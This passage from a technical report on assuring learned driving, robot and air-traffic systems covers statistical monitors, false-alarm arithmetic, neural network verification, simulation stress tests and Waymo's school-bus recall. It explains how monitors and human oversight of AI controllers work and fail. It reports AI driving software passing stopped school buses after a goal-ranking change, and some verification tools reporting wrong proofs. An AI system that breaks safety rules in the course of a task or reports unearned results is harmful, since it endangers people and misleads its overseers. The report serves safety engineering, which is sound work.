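4. Choose an acceptable failure rate δ, and use the error at position (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the bound.

With 999 recordings and an allowed failure rate of 10%, the bound is the 900th smallest prediction error. If a new scene comes from the same source as the recordings, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it has at least a 90% chance of being within the bound. This guarantee holds for any network and any pattern of errors. The planner then adds the bound to the distance it keeps from each predicted position.

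Covering a whole path takes more data, because the planner has to divide the acceptable failure rate among the moments it predicts. If the total is 5% across 20 moments, each moment gets 0.25%, which requires at least 399 recordings. With exactly 399, the bound is the largest error among them.

The same procedure can set an alarm threshold. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) set one for each task from 19 successful runs, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Since (19 + 1) × 0.95 = 19, the threshold was the highest score in any of the 19 runs. A new successful run then has at most a 5% chance of setting off the alarm, but the procedure gives no limit on how many failures the monitor misses.

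The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that swapping the new case with any of the recordings would not change the probabilities. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) shows this with real driving data and a simple model that assumes other vehicles keep their speed and heading for six seconds. The 90% bound for vehicles driving straight was 20.3 metres, but it covered only 66.9% of cases when vehicles were turning. Moving from Boston to Singapore hardly changed the errors, so an operational design domain that lists cities would have missed the shift from straight driving to turning.

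Widening the bound to between 30 and 37 metres restored the coverage, but engineers have to state in advance how large a shift they expect. A circle with a radius of 30 metres around every turning car also leaves a planner very little road. A better prediction model would allow a smaller circle, though the same kind of shift could affect it too. Some shifts are gradual, and *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) names sensor drift and hardware wear as reasons to recalibrate. The car can also cause a shift itself. A pedestrian who sees it slow down may well step out, but Lindemann and colleagues have to assume that its movements don't affect what pedestrians do.

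### A hundred false alarms for each real one

Suppose that one driving segment in 100,000 is dangerous, and that a monitor catches 99% of the dangerous segments and falsely flags 0.1% of the safe ones. Ten million segments then include 100 dangerous ones, of which the monitor catches 99. It also flags about 10,000 safe segments, so there are about 100 false alarms for every real one. In general, if π is the share of segments that are dangerous, β the share of those that the monitor catches, and α the share of safe segments that it flags, the chance that an alarm is real is

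πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

which here is about 1%. Catching every dangerous segment would leave it at 1%. To make half the alarms real, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to one safe segment in 100,000.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week. If a segment is a tenth of a mile, a monitor with these invented rates would raise about 40,000 false alarms a week, or 240 an hour. If each alarm only saves a video clip, two people could keep up with reviewing them at 30 seconds a clip. If each alarm makes a car brake hard, the monitor would probably cause crashes.

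### Waiting for more evidence

Evidence that is weak in a single camera frame can add up over several. A standard method from factory quality control, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, keeps a running score S and updates it after each observation x:

S = max(0, previous S + ln(P(x in danger) / P(x in normal driving)))

Suppose a check flags 60% of frames when a danger is developing and 10% of frames otherwise. Each flag adds ln(0.6/0.1), or 1.79, to the score, and each frame without a flag subtracts 0.81. During a danger the score rises by about 0.75 per frame on average. The table shows the effect of different alarm thresholds for a car at 50 km/h with ten frames a second. If frames are independent, the average time between false alarms is at least e^h frames for a threshold of h.

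| Threshold | Average time between false alarms, at least | Approximate delay in a real danger | Distance covered during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 seconds | 0.7 s | 9 m |
| 10 | 37 minutes | 1.3 s | 19 m |
| 15 | 91 hours | 2.0 s | 28 m |

If frames were independent, each further 0.7 seconds of waiting would make false alarms about 150 times rarer. The true gain is smaller, because a shadow that causes an error in one frame will probably cause one in the next. And a car that travels 28 metres while gathering evidence has already gone further than the 23 metres it needs to stop. Gathering evidence slowly therefore suits the detection of a camera lens clouding over, but not of a child running into the road.

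### How well failure predictors work

Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, built a monitor for three driving models in the CARLA simulator. It computes a risk score from each model's internal description of other road users, the car itself and the map. They trained it to recognise the last two seconds before a collision, a missed red light or stop sign, or a departure from the route. They fixed the alarm thresholds before testing the monitor on 220 new routes.

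| Driving model | Failures with a warning beforehand | Safe frames falsely flagged | Average warning time, counting misses as zero | Average warning time when there was a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 72% | 6.4% | 1.2 s | 1.6 s |
| UniAD | 72% | 5.5% | 1.2 s | 1.6 s |
| VAD | 69% | 2.7% | 1.1 s | 1.6 s |

At 50 km/h, a car covers 22 metres in 1.6 seconds, so an average warning comes almost early enough for a full stop. Only warnings in the last two seconds counted, so the true lead may sometimes be longer. The false alarms are a bigger obstacle because they take up 1.6 to 3.8 seconds of every minute of safe driving, far too much for emergency braking. These planners also fail often, so an alarm is more likely to be real than it would be with a better planner.

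Monitoring a planner's internal features doesn't always predict failures better than simpler methods. On an earlier set of routes, a simple score for how much DriveTransformer's successive plans and commands changed gave a warning before 60% of failures, compared with 44% for the internal monitor, and had slightly fewer false alarms. The internal monitor did better on the other two models. Advani and colleagues trained monitors on labelled failures of VAD, counting only large deviations from the human path as failures. The monitor that used internal planning features ranked a bad plan as riskier than a good one 87% of the time. A monitor that used only the car's motion, the route command and the planned path did so 92% of the time, and adding the internal features didn't detectably improve it.

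Even 92% may overstate the monitors' performance. When Advani and colleagues tested whether monitors could predict which plans would pass within a metre of another road user, both kinds scored only about 70%. Both scored above 90% at predicting which plans would end up heading in the wrong direction, but mostly because such errors happen in turns and the monitors could detect a turn. Among sharp turns alone, they did little better than chance.

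In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a failure monitor for robot arms only on the part of each failed run before the failure. They suspected that training on the whole run would teach it to recognize a dropped bowl rather than what leads to one. On tasks that needed an unfamiliar skill, their monitor caught 39% of failures in time, averaged over false-alarm rates of up to 40%, compared with 30% for the strongest earlier learned monitor.

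Their way of setting the threshold is probably the more useful contribution. It issues a threshold only if the calibration data support both a limit on false alarms and a minimum share of failures caught in time. Depending on the limits, it issued none in 4 to 7 of 14 tests, so engineers at least learn before deployment that the monitor isn't good enough. When it did issue a threshold, the false-alarm limit held on unfamiliar tasks in 40% to 86% of tests, compared with at most 21% for two conventional methods. That is a large improvement, but a limit that may fail more than half the time is a poor basis for a safety case.

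Published detection rates are not always comparable, because studies count different alarms. Podolinsky and colleagues count only alarms raised by the time a failure begins, whereas the surgical robot study counts only alarms from that moment on. A short detection time does not by itself show that a monitor works well. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a monitor can achieve one by flagging every run immediately.

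General-purpose AI models that process video have a similar problem with timing. In *PaSBench-Video* (2026), the models that detected more dangers also tended to raise more false alarms. On driving videos, 90% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures and 72% of Claude Opus 4.7's were warnings that came before the danger began. Both models now have successors.

### From an alarm to a safe stop

An alarm is useful only if someone has already decided how to respond to it. In the warehouse example from Tinglong Dai and colleagues, the response had two steps, a return to a simple ordering rule and then a person's authorisation. Their general scheme adds a milder first step, narrowing the range of permitted actions. For the car whose filter corrections rose from 2 to 8 per 1,000 commands, the operator could lower its top speed at once and send it back to the depot if the rate stayed high for ten minutes. A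 named safety manager would then decide when it could return to service.

A car that can't continue has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state in which the remaining risk is as low as circumstances allow. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems that stop immediately, systems that keep going in a limited way, for example to reach the hard shoulder, and systems with enough spare equipment to carry on as normal. They measure how long a car takes to detect a fault, start the manoeuvre and reach the stopped state, and compare the total with the time before the fault can cause harm.

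Suppose a car at 50 km/h loses its forward sensors just after they showed 60 metres of clear road ahead. If it takes one second to detect the fault and another half second to start braking at 3 m/s², it covers 14 + 7 + 32 = 53 metres and stops in time. If detection takes two seconds, it stops after 67 metres, 7 metres beyond the road the sensors had shown to be clear.

The planned safe stop may not be possible when the car needs it. For example, a parked lorry can block the shoulder, leaving the car to stop in a live lane, where it is stable but not safe. Shinde and colleagues therefore want developers to report how often the manoeuvre succeeds for each combination of fault type and conditions, with a confidence bound. To show a success rate of 99% with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 300 successes in a row for each combination.

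### Handing over to a person

A remote assistant typically sees the car's video and answers queries the car sends, while the car keeps control of the brakes and steering. This works best after the car has stopped, when a delay of a few seconds matters little. The assistant can still be wrong, as in Austin, so a monitor should raise an alarm whenever the answer conflicts with what the cameras show. A power cut that switches off a city's traffic lights could also lead hundreds of cars to request help at once.

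Handing control to someone inside the car is harder. *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) explains that a person busy with something else has to regain awareness of the traffic before acting. If this takes six seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 83 metres. The paper proposes software that predicts situations the car can't handle, so that it can ask the person to take over earlier, and an experiment to test whether early requests and explanations help. A warning of 1.6 seconds is too short for a distracted person, so a fallback controller has to handle sudden dangers, and a human can take over only when a problem develops slowly.

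Designers also cannot count on the driver to step in unprompted. In *BATON*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 1,793 occasions when drivers took back control from driver assistance, in 162 hours of everyday driving. Models could recognise a takeover from the driver's use of the controls. Without those signals, and using only data from before the takeover began, they did little better than guessing from how common takeovers are.

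### A human supervisor in air traffic control

Aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so an air traffic system has to fall back on a person who can take over at any moment. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a plausible trial in one sector of the London Area Control Centre's airspace. The trial has not taken place, but the agent has already trained in a simulation based on data from more than 20 million flights. The agent, a small network with about 8,000 parameters, recommends turns and changes of altitude. A human controller would accept, change or reject each recommendation, and only the controller would speak to pilots.

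The plan uses three signals. One is the agent's own estimate of how well things will go from here, which may drop suddenly as a conflict develops. Another is entropy, a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its probability over the possible actions:

H = −Σ p ln p

With five options, H is 0.22 if the agent gives one option a probability of 96% and the others 1% each, and 1.61 if it gives each option 20%. The third signal is a traffic pattern unlike those in training. If these signals suggest that the agent has left the conditions in which it performed well, the response is closer supervision or a return to manual control.

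Thresholds for estimated future reward and entropy have yet to be set. A low estimate of future reward may only mean that the sector is busy, so the trial would have to establish how the estimate relates to actual safety margins. Low entropy does not prove safety, because an agent can be certain and wrong. If a radar feed drops out or a flight plan is out of date, the agent may go on recommending turns for aircraft that are no longer where its data place them, with no obvious sign of the error. The monitor must therefore also check the data, for instance by raising an alarm when an aircraft's position is more than a few seconds old.

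Responsibility is assigned more clearly, though not completely. The controller answers for every instruction to a pilot, a dedicated safety officer watches the trial, and an oversight board decides whether it continues. The case study leaves some questions open, including who may halt the trial and on what grounds.

The hardest problem is keeping the controller alert. Decades of aviation research have found that people who only monitor an automated system gradually lose their mental picture of the situation. Explanations may help, but reading them takes attention away from the traffic. A better agent could make this worse by making errors rarer. If it makes 50 recommendations per shift and one in 10,000 is dangerous, a controller will see a dangerous one about once in 200 shifts, or roughly once a year. A falling rate of rejected recommendations could mean that the agent has improved or that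 the controller has stopped checking. The organisers could find out which by inserting deliberately bad recommendations into simulator sessions and counting how many the controllers catch.

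## Proofs and stress tests before deployment

An air traffic controller who sees one dangerous recommendation a year learns little about when the agent fails. Before deployment, engineers can look for failures much faster and without harming anyone. They can try to prove that a network never makes a certain kind of error, or search in simulation for situations in which it does.

To prove a property of a neural network f, engineers choose a region X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and show that

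f(x) is in Y for every x in X

Even a million tests leave gaps between the tested inputs, but a proof covers the whole region.

Suppose a tiny network takes a car's offset from the lane centre, x, and returns the size of a steering correction, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The offset is between −1 and 1 metre, and ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Engineers want to prove that the correction never exceeds 1.5. Each term is between 0 and 1, so adding their maximums gives an upper limit of 2, which is too high to prove this. A verification tool then splits the problem at x = 0. If x is positive, the second term is zero and the correction is at most 1. If x is negative, the first term is zero and the correction is again at most 1, which completes the proof.

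A network with 300 ReLU units could have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of units being on or off. Verification tools avoid checking most of them because limits on the inputs and a few case splits often determine the states of the remaining units.

### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, which gives unmanned aircraft turning advice to avoid other aircraft. It originally looked up this advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and that size was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Developers explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and both speeds. Its five outputs are scores for flying on and for turning gently or sharply to either side, and the system chooses the action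 with the lowest score.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of these networks, most of them on only some of the 45. One property was that, in certain conditions, the network never advises flying on when another aircraft is directly ahead. Across 171 combinations of property and network, they proved that the property held in 130, found violations in 36 and ran out of time on five. Proving one property for 41 networks took about 110 hours.

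Thirty-five of the violations were of a single property, which required that flying on never have the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. These violations were judged acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, which the property had wrongly failed to allow for. The remaining violation was a real discrepancy with the original table, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

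Katz and colleagues didn't prove that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision. Their software also used rounded arithmetic, so its answers were not fully guaranteed to be correct.

### What current tools can handle

Verification tools have improved greatly since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of just under two minutes per problem. The table gives results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, on selected networks.

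| Network | Parameters | Proved | Violation found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers for small photos | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Conventional classifiers for small photos | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16, a large photo classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

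The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, but its 18 problems involve pixel changes that leave the tool with little to split. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are harder because they contain more complicated operations than ReLU, and the ones in the competition were tiny. A vision-language-action model is far beyond this range, but the air traffic agent planned for London has only about 8,000 parameters, fewer than an ACAS Xu network. Current tools could probably verify some of its properties.

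Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it loses some accuracy. One network trained to withstand slight pixel changes classified 84% of small photos correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove it robust on 66%. For a network trained to withstand changes four times as large, the figures were 57% and 35%.

The tools also make mistakes. In the main part of the competition, the fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these problems, had left out any for which it found a violation, so a tool that always answered "proved" could have done equally well. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. Ladner and colleagues want tools eventually to produce proofs that other software can check, which a safety case would also need.

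### From a network to a moving vehicle

A network's output changes the vehicle's position and speed, which then become its next input. To prove something about this closed loop, engineers combine the network with equations for the vehicle and calculate the reachable set, meaning every state the vehicle could be in at each moment:

1. Start with a set of possible positions and speeds.
2. Calculate limits on the commands the network could give in those states.
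3. Use the vehicle's equations to calculate limits on the states it could reach before the next command.
4. Repeat from the new set, and check that it never includes an unsafe state.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe a cruise-control network with five layers of 20 neurons in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. The car starts at about 30 m/s, 79 to 100 metres behind another car, which then brakes with a command of −2 m/s². The tool CORA took about three seconds to prove that, for the next five seconds, the gap stays above 10 metres plus the distance the car travels in 1.4 seconds. The proof covers every starting state in the stated ranges, but only one fairly gentle braking command.

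The calculation has to round outwards so that it never omits a possible state. If each step makes the calculated set of states 10% too wide, the set is more than 100 times too wide after 50 steps. Simulated runs of a spacecraft-docking network looked stable, but CORA's reachable set grew so fast that the tool could prove nothing. Training for robustness can help here too. CORA took 412 seconds to verify one navigation network and 2.3 seconds to verify another that its developers had trained for robustness.

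A test of VerticalCAS, a related collision-avoidance system, shows what the earlier ACAS Xu proofs left out. One aircraft descends towards another about 130 feet below, and they must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. CORA proved that they would for descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second if the pilot responded to the advice with average force, but only for 19.5 if the pilot responded as weakly as the rules allow. At 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second, even the strongest permitted climb would have been too late from some starting positions, so better networks could not have fixed those cases.

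### Pixel changes are not road scenes

Most proofs about image networks start from one photo and allow each pixel to become slightly brighter or darker. For the transformers in the competition, the limit was one step on a 255-step brightness scale. This range includes a vast number of images, nearly all of which look like the original with faint noise. It doesn't include a photo of the same street taken a tenth of a second later, because moving the edge of a white van by one pixel can change the brightness there by 100 steps or more. Even if every such proof succeeds, the network could still fail to detect a school bus in rain.

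In one set of problems in the competition, the tools proved that indoor object classifiers keep the right label when the camera moves by tiny amounts, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in less than a millionth of a second.

Engineers can also put an image generator in front of the network and prove properties of the two together. For an aircraft taxiing on the ground, the inputs to this combination were the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that vary the rest of the picture. Several tools proved 59 of 60 properties of the combination. This is much closer to a proof about scenes, but it covers only scenes the generator can produce, so it leaves out snow on the taxiway if the two numbers can't represent it.

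### Searching for failures

Stress testing requires only a closed-loop simulator in which the planner can drive, not equations for the planner. The simplest approach is to sample scenarios at random, but if one in 10,000 ends in a crash, engineers need about 10,000 runs to find each one. An optimiser needs fewer runs because it uses near misses to choose the next scenario. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead and the car misses them by 2 metres, the optimiser tries 18 metres next.

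*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) reviews several ways to stress-test a planner in simulation. Adaptive stress testing looks for the failure-causing disturbances that are most likely to occur. Fuzzing repeatedly alters scenarios and keeps the changes that bring the planner closer to failure. Importance sampling also lets engineers estimate how often failures would happen. Suppose one lead car in 10,000 brakes hard in real traffic. The simulator can make one in 100 do so, and engineers then count each resulting crash as a hundredth of a crash.

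A search that rewards only crashes will soon make a hostile car swerve into the planner's car, which no planner could prevent. *Dynasto* (2026) therefore applies rules for plausible driving and a safe-distance model to the hostile car, and varies the starting positions. It found 60% to 70% more valid failures than training the hostile car by reinforcement learning alone, though the tests covered only two controllers in a simple highway simulator.

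*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) measured how many avoidable failures such a method exposes. A language model drafted formal conditions for a dangerous encounter, and software generated scenes to fit them. Two generative planners then drove four times in each original and generated scene. A failure was a collision caused by the planner's fault or a departure from the drivable area.

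| Scenes | Planner | Failures, original | Failures, generated | Increase in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonRoad collection | Diffusion Planner | 3% | 13% | 3 to 18 |
| CommonRoad collection | Flow Planner | 4% | 18% | 5 to 25 |
| Group with a braking attacker | Diffusion Planner | 2% | 15% | 6 to 20 |
| Group with a braking attacker | Flow Planner | 9% | 58% | 38 to 65 |

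In the last group, every failure was a collision with the braking car, which the planner could have avoided by braking once the attack became visible. This gives Flow Planner's developers a specific fault to repair, but not an estimate of how often it would occur on the road, because the method chose the scenes for their difficulty.

### Designing for the worst nearby distribution

Engineers can also use stress tests to choose a design. If θ is the design, x a scenario and C(θ, x) the cost of the outcome, the usual aim is to minimise the average cost over the expected distribution of scenarios, P₀:

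min over θ of E[C(θ, x)], with x drawn from P₀

Distributionally robust optimisation adds an adversary. It may replace P₀ with any distribution P in a set 𝒫 of plausible alternatives, and it picks the one that is worst for the chosen design:

min over θ, max over P in 𝒫, of E[C(θ, x)], with x drawn from P

Suppose a car is about to pass a double-parked van. In one scenario nobody is behind the van, and in the other a pedestrian steps out. The designer expects a pedestrian 1% of the time. The costs below are invented.

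| Choice | Cost, nobody there | Cost, pedestrian | Average cost at 1% | Worst average, 0–5% | Worst average, 0–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at 30 km/h | 0 | 100 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 100 |
| Pass at 15 km/h | 2 | 20 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 20 |
| Wait | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8 |

Passing at 30 km/h has the lowest average cost under the original estimate. If the true chance of a pedestrian could be as high as 5%, passing at 15 km/h has the best worst case, but it raises the average cost by 1.2 if the original estimate was right. If the designer allows for any probability up to 100%, the car waits behind every van. The choice switches from 30 to 15 km/h when the upper limit reaches 2.4%, and from 15 km/h to waiting when it reaches 33%.

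So the result depends heavily on the size of the set. Dai and colleagues recommend calibrating it on past periods of stress. If fleet records show pedestrians stepping out 4% of the time near schools in the afternoon, a limit of 5% covers those streets. Dai and colleagues also want an alarm to go off during operation when conditions exceed the limit, since the worst-case figure then no longer holds.

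In real traffic the adversary can vary far more than one probability, and nobody can list all the alternatives by hand. A transport model can generate them by moving recorded scenes towards worse ones. If T(x) is the new version of scene x, developers can train the model to maximise

E[C(θ, T(x))] − λE[‖T(x) − x‖²]

The first term favours scenes with a high cost, and the second penalises large changes. For example, suppose that λ is 1 and that the cost rises by 6 for each metre closer to the car that a pedestrian steps out. Moving the pedestrian d metres closer then gains 6d − d², which is largest at 3 metres. If the pedestrian is so far away that a few metres make no difference to the cost, the pedestrian is not moved.

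Dai and colleagues propose generating worst cases in this way but report no experiment. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) similarly uses a trained diffusion planner to steer one hostile car in the nuPlan simulator. Guidance pushes that car into conflict with the planner under test, while the diffusion planner's training on ordinary driving should help keep the car's movements realistic. The method sets no limit on the distance from the recorded distribution, so it is a search for failures rather than a robust optimisation.

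### When the disturbances or the simulator are wrong

The most serious objection is that the disturbance that causes a failure may be one that nobody included in the set. The failure in Austin involved a remote assistant's wrong answer, so a search that varied only traffic and weather would never have found it. Enlarging the set to include more extreme traffic and weather wouldn't help either, because an assistant's wrong answer is a different kind of disturbance.

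Records of past failures can suggest disturbances that designers overlooked. In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) used language models to turn US crash reports into simulated scenarios, and found failures when limited to 20 tests. But crash reports leave out incidents without a crash, as in Austin, and failures that haven't happened yet. The hazard analysis described earlier complements them by identifying how each command could be unsafe before anyone has seen it go wrong.

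The simulator may also be wrong. If a simulated car brakes at 8 m/s² but the real car manages only 6, the simulated car stops from 50 km/h in 12 metres and the real one needs 16. With a pedestrian 14 metres ahead, the simulation shows a safe stop, but the real car would hit them at about 18 km/h. Other people's behaviour is harder to simulate than braking. In the nuPlan tests with the hostile car, the pedestrians and cyclists repeated recorded movements, so a pedestrian would keep walking even if the car was now in the way. Guan and colleagues list the validation of learned simulators among the field's open problems.

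Engineers can repeat simulated runs on a test track and compare the results. They should include runs in which nothing went wrong, because repeating only the crashes would show how many of them were false but not how many real crashes the simulator misses. An inaccurate simulator is less of a problem when searching for failures than when constructing a proof or estimating risk, because a failure that also occurs on the track is real.

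### Evidence for each control point

Proofs are most useful for safety filters, because the switching rule and the fallback controller are small and engineers can write down what each must do. A reachable-set calculation can then confirm that the fallback can bring the car to a stop from every state the rule treats as recoverable. For corrections during generation, the proof covers only the correction step, so the velocity field can be any size.

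A proof can show that faint noise won't change a stop-arm detector's answer on a particular photo. Proofs mostly can't cover a system's written reasons, because nobody has formally defined what makes a sentence about a street true. Engineers can still search for scenes in which the written reason contradicts the path, the planner and a learned checker both accept a dangerous path, or a monitor raises its alarm too late for the vehicle to stop. To test a handover, they also have to vary what the person does, including giving wrong answers.

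After retraining, engineers have to repeat any proof about the planner's network, but not proofs about the filter. They can also rerun every scene in which earlier searches found a failure. If the developer trained the new planner on those scenes, passing them is weak evidence, and only a new search can show whether the planner now fails elsewhere.

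## Records, permissions and changes: what regulators and operators control

After a retrained planner passes every test, regulators and operators still decide whether to release it, and they have other controls outside the software. A regulator can refuse permission to drive or limit it to certain streets and hours. It can require manufacturers to keep records and report incidents. It can also examine updates before cars receive them and order a recall when a defect appears later.

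These powers vary by jurisdiction. In the European Union, a manufacturer needs an authority's approval before selling a vehicle type, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how authorities approve fully automated vehicles. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly acts after it learns of a defect. States control permits, and in October 2023 California suspended the robotaxi company Cruise's permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

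A permit can limit a machine without any change to its model. Dai and colleagues describe operational autonomy along six dimensions, including the range of actions a system may take, its authority to commit to them, and the ways people can override it. Taking a car off the road at school pick-up times reduces its range of actions, and requiring a person to approve every restart beside a school bus reduces its authority to commit to them.

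### The school-bus recall

Waymo had long designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and by mid-September it had deployed the release widely. In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that the new predictions led some cars stopping for a school bus to calculate that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. These cars then drove past the extended stop arm to clear the way.

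Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. Engineers identified the fault only in October, while analysing a rise in such events. By then a news report had shown a Waymo car driving around a bus in Atlanta, also on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October with one incident on file. Its staff reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that a fleet covering about two million miles a week had very likely done the same thing before.

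On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to issue a fix outside the normal release schedule. Cars received it in stages between 5 and 17 November, with the last update coming eight weeks after the first known case. With the fix, keeping out of another vehicle's way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus.

Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter dated 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, recorded by the district's own bus cameras. Five came after Waymo assured the district in writing on 5 November that updates were in place. In one, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Some of these five cars may not yet have had the fix, but in that case Waymo's assurance was premature.

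The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked Waymo whether it had complied, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The company would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall on 2 December, after reviewing how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

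The behaviour recurred. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test with two cars, and "another two or three violations" followed, a district official said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By late January the district had documented 23 violations, according to Education Week. These included the 12 January case, in which the remote assistant wrongly answered "No". The recall had corrected how the software ranked two goals, but that did not protect against false information from a person. The NTSB found that five other vehicles also passed the bus that morning. This lends some support to Waymo's comparison with human drivers, although Texas law makes no allowance for human drivers or for Waymo's cars.

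In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the remedy had worked. Most of the incidents came after Waymo said every car had the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026). Both statements can be true if the later incidents were concentrated in the winter.

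The absence of citations is unlikely to be luck. Waymo received 12 in about seven weeks of autumn 2025. At that rate it would have received about 30 in the roughly 18 school weeks between the end of March and early November. But a citation requires somebody to record the violation and the police to act on it, and a count of zero doesn't show what changed. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the incidents after the fix. If many resemble the one in January, the recall removed one cause of the hazard and left others in place.

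### Which records an investigator needs

The main US reporting order for automated vehicles covers crashes, so it may not apply when a car passes a school bus without hitting anybody. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records that a mandatory crash report prompted the investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in January 2026. In the bus case, regulators relied on information from journalists and a school district. NHTSA has since asked to renew its reporting requirement for three years, with less paperwork and more focus on safety-critical information.

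Once the investigation was open, NHTSA could demand far more. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Without that number, nobody can tell whether 19 violations came from 200 encounters or 20,000. For each incident it also asked for:

- the software version, and any request to a remote assistant
- video from at least 30 seconds before the violation to 30 seconds after it
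- a synchronised display of the car's planned path and the predicted movements of other road users
- a short explanation of the software's decision, with further views of perception or planning if the video left it unclear

NHTSA also asked Waymo for every relevant design change made since March 2020 or planned for the next 120 days. Refusing to answer could cost Waymo up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

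Readable outputs can help investigators even if they are useless for preventing the incident. A display of predicted movements might show that the software had predicted the bus would pull away, which would point to the August change. If a planner has no such outputs, investigators get the video, the path and the company's explanation, which can be as hard to check as a sentence written by a driving model.

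### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The forum adopted two documents with the same technical requirements, because countries belong to different treaties. Under UN Regulation No. 185, one country's authority approves a vehicle type and other countries that apply the regulation recognise the approval, as AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains. The Global Technical Regulation serves countries such as the United States, which must first bring it into their own law.

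Both documents depend on five kinds of evidence. The safety management system is the manufacturer's set of procedures for finding and controlling risks, from design to retirement, and must pass an audit. The safety case is the manufacturer's argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Tests in simulation, on tracks and on public roads support that argument, and the manufacturer must show that the test methods are credible, for example by comparing simulated braking with real braking. After deployment, the manufacturer must report what Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* calls "critical and significant occurrences". Each vehicle must also store data about its automated driving.

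According to TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, the stored data serve two purposes. They show whether the software or a person was in control, which in Britain can decide who is legally liable. They also help investigators reconstruct how the system responded, because a triggering event starts a more detailed recording. A proposed amendment of May 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), specified images from seven seconds before the event to seven seconds after it. That is enough for most crashes, but it could easily miss the start of a wait behind a school bus. If only crashes and similar events trigger the recording, illegally passing the bus would leave no detailed record.

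None of the five requires an assessor to read the model's parameters.

| Requirement | What an assessor needs | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
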